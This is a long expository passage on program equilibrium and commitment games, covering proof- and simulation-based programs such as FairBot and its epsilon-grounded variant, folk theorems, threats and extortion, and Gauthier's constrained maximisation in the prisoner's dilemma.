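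The match also holds with Hofstadter's payoffs, where a lone defector gets 5. With these payoffs, the best way to take advantage of tit for tat can be to defect only some of the time, and δ has to be at least two thirds to prevent this. The ε-grounded FairBot likewise has to copy with probability at least two thirds. If ε is 0.4, a program that always defects against it gets 2.6, one that always cooperates gets 3, and one that cooperates with probability five sixths gets slightly more than 3.

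Still, the two games differ in what happens to a defector. In the repeated game, Bob's tit for tat defects because Alice defected in an earlier round, and she has already collected her 4. In the program game, Bob's program responds to a defection that happened only in its simulation, and it plays that response in the same round as Alice's real move.

Oesterheld generalised the method to other two-player games and other strategies. The designer specifies an opening move, which the program makes with probability ε, and a response to each move the simulated opponent might make. Any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move can become a program this way. Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy, including how much an opponent can outscore it.

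The opening move matters a good deal. If both programs copy but open with defection, every chain ends in D and both always defect. Suppose instead that Alice's program opens with cooperation and Bob's with defection, with ε at 0.1. A chain ends in C if Alice's program stops it and in D if Bob's does, so Alice's program cooperates about 53% of the time and Bob's about 47%. Alice averages about 1.9 and Bob about 2.1, close to the 2 that two tit-for-tat players average when they take turns defecting.

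Forgiveness helps here, as it does in the repeated game. If Alice's program also cooperates after half of the simulated defections, the averages rise to about 2.6 for her and 2.9 for Bob. Bob still has no reason to exploit her, because the degree of dependence is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, above one third.

Some well-known strategies don't fit this scheme. Grim trigger depends on whether the opponent has *ever* defected. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it needs both players' last moves. A program could get this information only by running more simulations, which brings back the problem of halting.

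### Simulation meets proof

CliqueBot and the ε-grounded FairBot don't get along. CliqueBot sees a different text and defects, and the other program copies the defection most of the time. A designer might worry that programs built on proof and programs built on simulation would fail in the same way. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that they usually cooperate. When FairBot meets an ε-grounded FairBot, the argument runs as follows:

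1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. This is how FairBot works.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make it cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded FairBot.

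The proof is easier for the variant of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Step 2 already proves that statement without Löb's theorem. Oesterheld explains that facing an ε-grounded FairBot is much like facing a copy of yourself, since it does what you do.

PrudentBot is the exception because it cooperates only if it can prove that the other program defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot therefore defects, and when ε is 0.1, it gets 1.3 and the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.9. Oesterheld proposes relaxing the test so that PrudentBot requires only that the other program defect against DefectBot with a probability of at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is no higher than 1 − ε.

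With that change, any two of these four programs form an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. So Alice and Bob don't have to agree on a method, but they do have to choose compatible numbers. For example, a PrudentBot that tolerates 5% cooperation with DefectBot will defect against a program whose ε is 10%.

### Running time

An ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with a copy of itself, but when ε is small it usually runs a long chain of simulations first. Filan thought this wasteful. The length of FairBot's proof of cooperation doesn't depend on ε, while the average number of simulations grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Oesterheld suggested having the program analyse the opponent's code before running it, much as a compiler looks for shortcuts. If the opponent is recognisably another ε-grounded FairBot, the analysis would show that the chain can only end in cooperation, and the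 program could skip the simulations. The program would only need to check for a few special cases, rather than run a general search for proofs.

Long simulations are a particular problem when the opponent has a deadline. The short post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that runs its opponent for one second, copies the result, and defects if there is no result yet. This program may well run out of time against an ε-grounded FairBot, which will then usually copy the defection, even though both designers wanted cooperation. One commenter proposed giving each program a limited number of computing steps, some of which it could pass to the programs it runs.

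The post also reports an attempt to avoid nested simulation. The proposed program edits a copy of its opponent's code, replacing every call in which the opponent runs it with the letter C, and cooperates if the edited code can no longer return D. It cooperates with an ε-grounded FairBot, which always returns C after the edit. But two copies of the proposed program defect against each other. Each inspects its opponent without running it, so its code contains no such call to replace and can still return D after the edit.

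### Unconditional cooperators

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Tit for tat has the same weakness in the repeated game, but a player there can experiment. Oesterheld gave the example of defecting once in round 20 to see whether the other player reacts. In a program game each player moves only once, so there is no later reaction to observe.

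The program needs to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. Filan pointed out that it is hard even to say what simulation would answer this. Running the opponent against DefectBot, as in PrudentBot's test, gives only a rough guide. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also warns that an opponent can read what it is playing against, so it can recognise such a test and act differently than in the real game. The question has a clearer meaning if programs can run one another but not read one another's code. The program could then run the opponent and return D whenever the opponent tries to run the program.

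A cruder option is to defect against any program that never reads its opponent's code. Oesterheld thought that someone trying to win a tournament should use many such checks, because a good share of the entries would be badly designed, but he found the approach unsatisfying as theory.

### Why a third player breaks the construction

In a three-player game, the obvious extension is to cooperate with probability ε and otherwise run both of the other programs. Each program then starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average. When ε is below one half, that average is more than one, so the simulations multiply faster than they finish.

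Let *f* be the chance that a program halts. It halts if it cooperates outright or if both of the programs it runs halt, so

*f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*².

The two solutions are *f* = 1 and *f* = ε/(1 − ε). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that for ε below one half, the chance of halting is no higher than ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.1, the programs halt only about 11% of the time. Raising ε above one half fixes this, but then each program ignores the others more than half the time.

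Programs can sometimes sustain cooperation by running just one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player dilemma in which cooperating lowers your own payoff by 1 and raises each of the others' by 1. Suppose that everyone submits a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies a randomly chosen opponent. If one player instead submits a program that defects with probability *q*, each of the others defects with probability *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), partly from copying the defector and partly from copying each other. On average, the defector gains *q* from its own defections and loses 2*q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) from the others', so defecting brings no net gain if ε is at most one third.

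This works because defecting punishes everyone, so players don't need to know who defected first. It fails in games where a player has to punish one particular defector, because an opponent who defects in the simulation may just be punishing someone else.

### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve the halting problem by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Before the game, every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

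1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is zero, make the opening move.
3. Otherwise, run every program, including this one, on shortened copies of the list, with anything from one to *T* numbers removed from the front.
4. Treat the results as a history of *T* rounds, and make the move that the chosen repeated-game strategy prescribes after that history.

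Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.52, 0.83, 0.07. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so *T* is 2.

| Numbers removed | The list begins | Round | What the programs respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 1 | Nothing (they make their opening moves) |
| 1 | 0.83, 0.07 | 2 | Everyone's moves in round 1 |
| 0 | 0.52, 0.83, 0.07 | 3, the real game | Everyone's moves in rounds 1 and 2 |

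A simulated program always has a shorter list to work through than the program that called it, so the process must end. Each program has access to the whole simulated history, so it can play any repeated-game strategy, such as grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, with any number of players.

These programs halt with probability 1, but unless they store the results of their simulations, their expected running time is infinite when ε is small, because the number of simulations grows exponentially with *T*. Nearly all of these simulations are duplicates. With three players, each round has only three different simulations, so a program that stores its results needs about 27 simulations on average when ε is 0.1. Cooper and colleagues prove that with storage, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε, provided the strategy itself is quick to compute.

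The result is a folk theorem. If the players could reach an outcome by coordinating their moves, and it gives each of them strictly more than the minimax payoff, then programs of this kind can sustain it as an equilibrium when ε is small enough. As with the ε-grounded FairBot, each player's payoff is ε times what the matching strategies would earn in the repeated game.

Relying on shared random numbers loses some of the robustness that made simulation attractive, because the designers have to choose the same source from the many public ones and use it in the same way. If they pick different values of ε, the programs still halt, but the correspondence with a repeated game no longer holds.

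The designers also have to agree about private randomness. A program that draws its own random numbers may act differently in the simulation and in reality, so Cooper and colleagues let the other programs detect and punish such draws. Filan thought this would be hard to coordinate on, since players might see nothing wrong with using their own random numbers. Oesterheld gave the example of a game in which you have to choose a password, which everyone else could work out if you had to use the shared numbers.

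### What private random numbers cannot do

Without a shared list, each program can only pass its private list to the programs it simulates. All the simulations inside one program still stop together, so the program halts. But Alice's program and Bob's now simulate different histories. In hers, a third player, Carol, might defect and both Alice and Bob might punish her, while in his everyone cooperates. Alice would then punish Carol in the real game without Bob.

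Cooper and colleagues show how much this matters with a game in which three pirates split 30 stolen gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. Any pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9 whatever the third one does. Punishing a defector therefore takes two pirates acting at the same time.

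With shared random numbers, it is an equilibrium for all three to cooperate. Without them, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability three quarters, using a random number that stays the same throughout each set of simulations. Each of the other two then has a three-quarters chance of seeing her defect, independently of what the other sees and of whether she really defects, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. When she defects, she gets 9 if both hire lawyers and 14 otherwise, or about 11.2 on average. When she cooperates, she averages about 9.4. Her overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 she would get by always cooperating.

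Under the rules of the game, pirate 1 keeps her 14 even if the other two punish her by defecting instead, and she averages about 10.7.

A different kind of simulating program can sometimes do better. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 to keep or send. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's once and sends the money if the result is to return $4. Player 2 can submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. It receives the money three times in four and averages $3 when it does, so it earns $2.25 on average, while a program that always returns $4 earns $2. But if player 1's program runs player 2's twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both results are to return $4, the program that sometimes keeps everything earns about $1.69. No probability of keeping everything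 then earns player 2 more than always returning $4. The extra run doesn't set off a growing chain of simulations, because player 2's program doesn't simulate any other program.

Running more simulations does not solve the pirates' problem. Cooper and colleagues prove a limit on all programs that use the others' code only by running it. The proof excludes programs that punish by never halting. They define a program's depth as the length of the longest chain of simulations it starts, which varies with its random numbers. If a program defects only when its depth is at least some number *t*, another program can observe the defection only when its own depth is at least *t* + 1.

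There is a largest *t* for which pirate 1's depth reaches *t* at least three quarters of the time. Suppose she defects whenever it does. To make this unprofitable, pirate 2 must notice at least three quarters of the time, so his depth must reach *t* + 1 that often. He could then defect whenever his depth reaches *t* + 1, and to deter him, pirate 1's depth would have to reach *t* + 2 at least three quarters of the time, which contradicts the definition of *t*. So no programs of this kind can keep all three pirates cooperating for certain, although a pair of threats to hire lawyers would be enough if the pirates could carry them out together.

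Researchers do not yet know exactly which outcomes simulating programs can sustain without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues answer the question for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. In these games, private random numbers are enough to sustain every outcome that the players can reach by choosing independently and that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs is such a game, since cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does.

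## Programs that carry threats

The three pirates could cooperate only under the threat that if one ran off with the gold, the other two would hire lawyers. CliqueBot's defection against any program whose text differs from its own can also be read as a threat, since it leaves the other player with a payoff of at most 1. Program games don't need a second round, but whether they need punishment is less clear and depends partly on the game.

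### The folk theorem for program games

Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In any finite game, if the players can reach an outcome by choosing independently, possibly at random, and it gives each player at least their minimax payoff, then some program equilibrium produces it. No program equilibrium gives a player less than their minimax payoff.

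In his construction, all the players submit the same program. It contains each player's part in the agreed outcome. For every player, it also contains the actions by which the others can hold that player to the minimax payoff. The program then does the following:

1. Look up which player it is acting for.
2. Compare each of the other programs with its own text, in order.
3. If one of them differs, help to hold its owner to the minimax payoff, and stop.
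4. If they all match, play this player's part in the agreed outcome.

Step 1 lets a single text produce different actions for different players. If only one player submits a different program, that player gets at most their minimax payoff and therefore does not gain by switching.

Tennenholtz notes the similarity to the folk theorem for repeated games, where players respond to past moves instead of program texts. He writes that a player who deviates will "be punished", which in the prisoner's dilemma means that the other player's program defects. His program therefore works like CliqueBot, except that the designers can write in agreements other than mutual cooperation.

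### An unfair equilibrium

The agreement can be lopsided. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. Alice and Bob could both submit the same program, which follows these terms if the other player's program has identical text and defects otherwise.

- Alice gets 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise: 1.8 on average.
- Bob gets 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise: 3.4 on average.

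If either player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Alice would prefer better terms, but she can't get them by changing only her own program.

More generally, if Alice cooperates with probability *a* and Bob with probability *b*, she averages 1 − *a* + 3*b* and he averages 1 − *b* + 3*a*. Each needs at least 1, so neither can cooperate more than three times as often as the other. The table shows what happens when Alice always cooperates.

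| Bob cooperates | Alice gets | Bob gets | Can it be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 60% of the time | 1.8 | 3.4 | Yes |
| One third of the time | 1 | 3.67 | Yes, though Alice would do as well by defecting |
| 20% of the time | 0.6 | 3.8 | No |
| Never | 0 | 4 | No |

The limit of one third comes from the one-third rule. Bob's program cooperates with probability *b* if Alice keeps the agreement and never cooperates otherwise, so *b* is the degree of dependence.

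Programs can also match the unfair split from the repeated game, where one player averaged 1.5 and the other 3.5. One player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, regardless of how patient they are.

The theorem doesn't determine which agreement Alice and Bob write down. If each submits a program with a split in their own favour, the texts differ and both get 1.

They could reduce this loss with a milder response. Suppose their program always cooperates with an exact copy and cooperates 60% of the time with anything else. A deviator can get at most 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, which is less than 3, so mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium. Two designers who word the program differently now get 2.2 each instead of 1. But the program gets only 0.4 against DefectBot, which gets 2.8. Oesterheld told Filan that game theory leaves it unclear how much to punish a player who defects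 5% more than agreed.

### A game that needs a penalty

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can respond to a defector by not cooperating. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which this isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from either player 2 or player 3 and give it to the other. Player 1's choice doesn't affect her own payoff.

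| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 2 and 3 cooperate, player 1 does nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Player 2 defects | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 2 defects and player 3 defects in response | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, and player 1 takes 3 from player 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. If player 3 responds by defecting, player 2 loses 3 and is still ahead. If player 1 also takes 3 from him, he ends up with 5 instead of the 6 he would get by cooperating. Tennenholtz's construction can therefore sustain cooperation here, but only if player 1 also punishes him.

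Without programs, players 2 and 3 would both defect, and they would get 8 each if player 1 did nothing. Under the agreement they get only 6 each, while player 1 gets 6 instead of nothing. Players 2 and 3 would therefore gain by abandoning the agreement together if player 1 then did nothing. But a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one player's deviation at a time, and either of them would get at most 5 by deviating alone.

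Programs that use simulation can also impose the penalty, even when their random numbers are private. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, each of the other players' programs detects defection with probability at least *q*(1 − ε). He gains 5*q* from defecting and loses at least 6*q*(1 − ε) from the responses, so he has no reason to defect if ε is at most one sixth.

For this to work, player 1's program needs a simulated history that shows who defected first. An ε-grounded program that runs only one opponent's program can't determine this, so it might take 3 from the wrong player. To deter player 2, it would have to run player 2's program more often than player 3's by more than 67 percentage points, and to deter player 3 it would have to do the reverse, so it can't deter both.

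### Withholding, penalties and retaliation

People use "punishment" to mean several things. One is withholding cooperation, or declining to give a benefit that you would give only as part of a deal. CliqueBot gets 1 by defecting against DefectBot and would get 0 by cooperating, so it loses nothing by withholding cooperation.

Another is a penalty fixed in advance, which a player commits to imposing even if it hurts them too. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give an example with these payoffs, Alice's first:

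| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice plays bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Left is always better for Bob, so without commitments Alice plays top and both get 2. If Bob commits to playing right when she plays top and left when she plays bottom, Alice gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom. She therefore plays bottom, and Bob gets 3. If she played top anyway, carrying out the threat would give him 2 less than playing left.

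Retaliation is also different, because it comes after an observed defection. Grim trigger retaliates by withholding cooperation, but a program in a program game can't retaliate, because its opponent hasn't acted yet when the program chooses.

One way to distinguish withholding from a penalty is to compare the deviator's payoff with what he would get if nobody could submit programs or make commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma, he would get 1, and he can still get 1 if he deviates from CliqueBot. In Bob's game, Alice would get 2 without his commitment, but she gets 0 if she resists the threat and 1 if she gives in. In the three-player game, player 2 would get 8 if player 1 left him alone, but he gets at most 5 if he deviates and 6 if he complies. So program equilibrium doesn't need penalties in the prisoner's dilemma, but the general theorem relies on them.

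### Why the threats are credible

In a repeated game, players usually need a reason to carry out a threat. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) uses a strategy with four phases. The players start with the agreed pattern of play. If someone deviates, they tell one another who did it and when, then move to a punishment phase and finally a reward phase. In folk theorems of this kind, the reward gives the punishers a reason to do their part. Tennenholtz's program needs neither the communication nor the reward, because comparing the texts identifies the deviator and nobody can revise the program's response.

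Harrenstein and colleagues show that in Bob's game, the credibility of his threat depends on whether he can bind himself before Alice moves. If she moves first and he can still change his mind, he does better by playing left once she has played top, so she has no reason to believe his threat. If he can bind himself before she moves, the threat becomes credible, but he can't call it off. If Alice had already committed to top without his knowing, both would then get 0.

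In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat to defect is credible without any commitment because defecting is the dominant choice. But Bob's promise to cooperate with Alice needs a commitment, since he could otherwise gain 1 by breaking it. So CliqueBot's fixed text matters mainly because it stops Bob from defecting while Alice cooperates.

### Conditional commitments

Programs are one way of making such commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies any device that chooses a player's action according to which device the other player has picked. In its example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. Either spouse can also go without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect.

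With the common payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer gets you 3 against another flexible lawyer, 4 against a cooperator without a lawyer, and 1 otherwise. No other choice ever does better, so it is an equilibrium for both sides to hire one. Kalai and colleagues compare the flexible lawyer to tit for tat, because if you give yours up, the other side switches from cooperating to defecting.

The comparison isn't exact. In their model, an uncommitted player's choice of action has to be private, so no device can respond to it. The flexible lawyer therefore defects against any spouse without a lawyer, even one who was going to cooperate.

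Each device also has to respond to the other device, not to the action it produces. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. If the promises apply to actual selling prices, no pair of prices satisfies both. If each shop instead undercuts the other's advertised price, both sell at $450.

The theorem covers every finite two-player game. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, a proposed lottery over the game's outcomes, and a fallback action. If the proposed lotteries match, the device adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from that lottery. If they don't match, both players take their fallback actions. In equilibrium, both propose the same lottery, pick their numbers uniformly at random, and choose fallbacks that hold the other to the minimax payoff. Neither can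 bias the draw, because if one number is uniformly random, the fractional part of the sum is too, whatever the other number is.

The lottery allows agreements that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. If they draw lots to decide who fights, they average 5 each. If they randomise separately and each fights with the same probability, they average at most 3.125 each. In the prisoner's dilemma with its usual payoffs, the lottery adds nothing, because a player's average depends only on how often each player cooperates.

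Kalai and colleagues conclude that players "do not have to resort to repetition" to escape dilemmas like this. But the players do have to coordinate. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking first.

### When one side commits first

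So far both players have committed at the same time. If Alice can commit first and Bob then just chooses an action, she can use threats to influence his choice. Harrenstein and colleagues give a method for finding her best commitment. She starts with the outcome she likes most, threatens to answer anything else Bob might do with the response that is worst for him, and moves to her next choice if the threat isn't strong enough.

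In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice would most like to defect while Bob cooperates. She can't get this by threatening to defect if he defects, which is her worst threat, because Bob would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Her next choice is mutual cooperation, which the same threat can secure because Bob gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

Alice can do better if she can commit to probabilities. Suppose she promises to cooperate 40% of the time if Bob cooperates, and to defect if he doesn't. Bob averages 1.2 by cooperating and gets 1 by defecting, so he cooperates, and Alice averages 3.6. As she lowers her probability of cooperating towards one third, her average approaches 3.67, the most that any agreement in the earlier table gave Bob.

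Harrenstein and colleagues call a set of optimal commitments made in order an "extortion". They prove that with two players, committing first never leaves you worse off than committing second, provided you can make your commitment conditional on the other's action. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, you lose if you commit to rock, but you win if you commit to beating whatever the other player chooses. With more players, going first can hurt even if commitments are conditional. In one of their three-player games, a player gets 1 by committing first and can get 2 by committing last, because the early commitment lets another player make a successful threat.

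The order in which players commit can also help both sides. *Sequential commitment games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2017) studies players who can commit to actions before a game with several decision points begins. For two players, it finds an order of commitment that always leads to an efficient outcome, meaning neither player could do better without the other doing worse. This holds for any preferences, as long as neither player is indifferent between two outcomes.

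### Is this deterrence under another name?

Program equilibrium can reasonably be called deterrence. Alice keeps to the agreement because if she deviated, Bob's program would respond and she would get less. A player facing grim trigger keeps to an agreement for the same reason. The programs can sustain the same kinds of outcomes as threats in a repeated game, and the proofs use the same minimax response. When the programs simulate a repeated game with shared random numbers, the payoffs match exactly after scaling.

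Someone who rejects the label can reply that the response is simultaneous, needs no history and never happens in equilibrium. The last point is weak, because grim trigger's punishment never happens either, as long as both players cooperate and see each other's moves correctly. Programs also do carry out their threats when something goes wrong. For example, if two designers word CliqueBot differently, the two versions defect against each other.

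Grim trigger punishes a defector only after they have collected the 4, so the punishment has to outweigh that gain, whereas a player who deviates from CliqueBot never gets the 4. Mistakes also do less damage with CliqueBot. If each of two CliqueBots has a separate 1% chance of misreading the other's text and defecting, both players still average 2.98. Between two grim-trigger players, a single error ends cooperation permanently.

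CliqueBot and FairBot don't use a history of play. Cooper and colleagues' programs build one from simulated rounds, and in the three-player game they need it to decide whom to penalise. This isn't retaliation either, because the defections in those rounds are only simulated, but the reasoning is much closer to that of a repeated game.

"Deterrence" is therefore a fair word for Bob's threat to play right and for player 1's penalty, but it fits CliqueBot less well. Alice would get 1 if there were no programs, and Bob's program gives her a way to get 3. That is closer to a conditional offer than to a threat, even though the arithmetic is the same.

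The word "threat" fits better when a strategy responds to how a player treats someone else. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) studies players who write their strategies in plain language and read each other's before deciding whether to share or take everything. He calls a strategy that takes from anyone who exploits others a "first-order deterrent". A "second-order deterrent" also takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, including unconditional cooperators. His reason for targeting unconditional cooperators is that they do as well as conditional ones when there are no defectors, so nothing stops them from becoming common, which would make defecting advantageous again. PrudentBot similarly defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot.

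Glass also describes a strategy that protects unconditional cooperators by treating each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator. With the common payoffs, you gain 1 for each unconditional cooperator you exploit and lose 3 for each protector who defects against you as a result. Exploitation therefore raises your total payoff only if there are more than three unconditional cooperators for every protector. Protectors and second-order deterrents would each cooperate with their own kind, but they defect against each other because they treat unconditional cooperators differently.

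## People whose intentions partly show

People can't run each other like programs or search each other's minds for proofs, but they often have a fair idea of whom they can trust. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to base a theory of morality on this ability. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) describes his starting point, the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever that pays. Hobbes believed that people would keep their agreements only under a ruler strong enough to enforce them, but Gauthier wanted an answer that didn't need one. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that trustworthy people do better than the Foole because others can partly see what kind of person they are dealing with, and make agreements only with those they trust.

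### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

A straightforward maximiser does whatever gives her the best outcome given what she expects the others to do, so she always defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she judges to be constrained maximisers too, and defects against everyone else.

In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden explains that a constrained maximiser thinks of her choice as her part in a joint strategy, a plan with a part for each player. If the players can't talk, the plan is the one they would have agreed on if they could have signed binding contracts. She does her part only if she is assured that the others will do theirs.

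Sugden illustrates this way of thinking with two footballers who have no time to talk. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance if they split up. Going right is a good move for either player only if the other goes right too, so neither can choose by asking "what should I do, given what he will do?" If they ask "what should we do?", the answer is clearly to go right. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second question also has an easy answer, but acting on it is harder because each player would gain 1 by defecting.

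Binmore and others have accused Gauthier of contradicting game theory, since a player who prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 3 seems bound to take the 4. Sugden replies that the payoffs can stand for what a person would choose when no other rational agent is involved. That definition leaves open whether she should choose the same way in a game.

### When constrained maximisers do better

Gauthier assumes that people are neither transparent nor opaque but translucent, so others judge them correctly more often than chance but not always. His comparison uses three numbers:

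- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Otherwise both defect.
- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits her.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Suppose people meet at random and play once, with the common payoffs. Everyone gets 1 from mutual defection. A constrained maximiser gains 2 whenever she and another recognise each other, and loses 1 whenever someone fools her. A straightforward maximiser gains 3 whenever he fools someone. So on average:

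- A constrained maximiser gets 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.
- A straightforward maximiser gets 1 + 3*rq*.

The constrained maximiser does better when

*p*/*q* > 3/2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p* must exceed *q* by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 1.56 |
| Nearly 100% | 1.5 |

Gauthier's own formula gives the same result. He scales the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0, and writes *u″* for mutual cooperation and *u′* for mutual defection. His condition is

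*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

Dividing the common payoffs by 4 makes *u″* 3/4 and *u′* 1/4. The first term is then 3/2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the constrained maximisers average 1.7 and the others 1.3. If people judge each other's intentions less accurately, so that *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.4, the constrained maximisers average 1.4 and the others 1.6.

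The one-third rule needs a small change here, because a constrained maximiser gives up 1 only when she cooperates. In the first example, her disposition raises her partner's chance of cooperating from 10% to 40%, which is worth 0.9 to her. She cooperates half the time, so she gives up an average of 0.5 and comes out 0.4 ahead.

The calculation treats *r* as given, which limits what it can show. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case holds only for one person entering a population of rule-followers, not for rational people who are all choosing what to be. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, as above, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers only if they already make up more than a sixth of the population. The first constrained maximiser in a population of straightforward maximisers would average 0.8 while everyone else got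 1. So a population of straightforward maximisers is also stable, much as mutual defection remains an equilibrium among programs.

### Why not fake it?

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy without being so, because you would get into the same agreements and could break them whenever that benefited you. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this. They sometimes can't hide their intentions when they negotiate, so on balance they do better by being trustworthy.

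This claim about *q* could be false. If half the population are constrained maximisers and *p* is 0.8, faking is worthwhile once it works more than 40% of the time. Constrained maximisers could become more suspicious, but they would then also turn away more of their own kind, so suspicion helps them only if it lowers *q* enough to make up for the fall in *p*.

One experiment partly supports Gauthier. In *Unravelling the relation between altruistic cooperativeness trait, smiles, and cooperation*, participants played a single prisoner's dilemma with a stranger, talked to someone for ten minutes, and then played another single game with that person. Those who were more cooperative in the first game showed more Duchenne smiles, which involve the muscles around the eyes and are supposed to advertise altruism, so a cooperative disposition seems to be somewhat visible. But neither the smiles nor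 how closely partners' smiles coincided predicted who cooperated in the second game.

### Is it rational to keep the agreement?

Suppose Gauthier is right about translucency. The rest of his argument, as MacIntosh outlines it in *Two Gauthiers?*, has two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate with similarly disposed people, because having it brings the highest payoff you can get in practice. Second, once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

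Most objections are to the second step. David Hume's example of two farmers, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difficulty. Bob's corn is ripe today and Alice's will be ripe tomorrow. Alice can see that Bob is a constrained maximiser, so she helps him today. Tomorrow, with his own harvest in, Bob gets 3 if he helps her and 4 if he stays at home. His disposition has already earned him Alice's help, so acting on it now would only lower his payoff.

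Parfit thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's intentions. One enslaves the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The only way to get free is to ignore the threats, so the second becomes someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up. If it is rational to act on any disposition you had good reason to acquire, the second islander should refuse and die.

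Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later required that you still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made your life go better. Parfit replies that ignoring threats may have saved the islander's life last year, but that this is no reason to die over a coconut today. Gauthier could require instead that the disposition be worth having at the moment of acting. Then the islander would not have to die over the coconut, but Bob would have no reason to help Alice unless he was negotiating another agreement at the time. Parfit concludes that Gauthier has shown, at most, that being trustworthy benefits us while we are making agreements.

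Constrained maximisers earn more if their dispositions show well enough, and Parfit's objection doesn't change that. CliqueBot avoids the objection because its source code is fixed.

MacIntosh (2022) proposes instead that Bob change what he wants, so that he cares more about keeping his promise than about what he would gain by breaking it. If he values returning Alice's help at 2, helping is worth 5 to him and staying at home is worth 4, so he helps because he prefers to. If both farmers feel this way, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. This solution seems sound, but it depends on people being able to revise their aims when doing so would benefit them.

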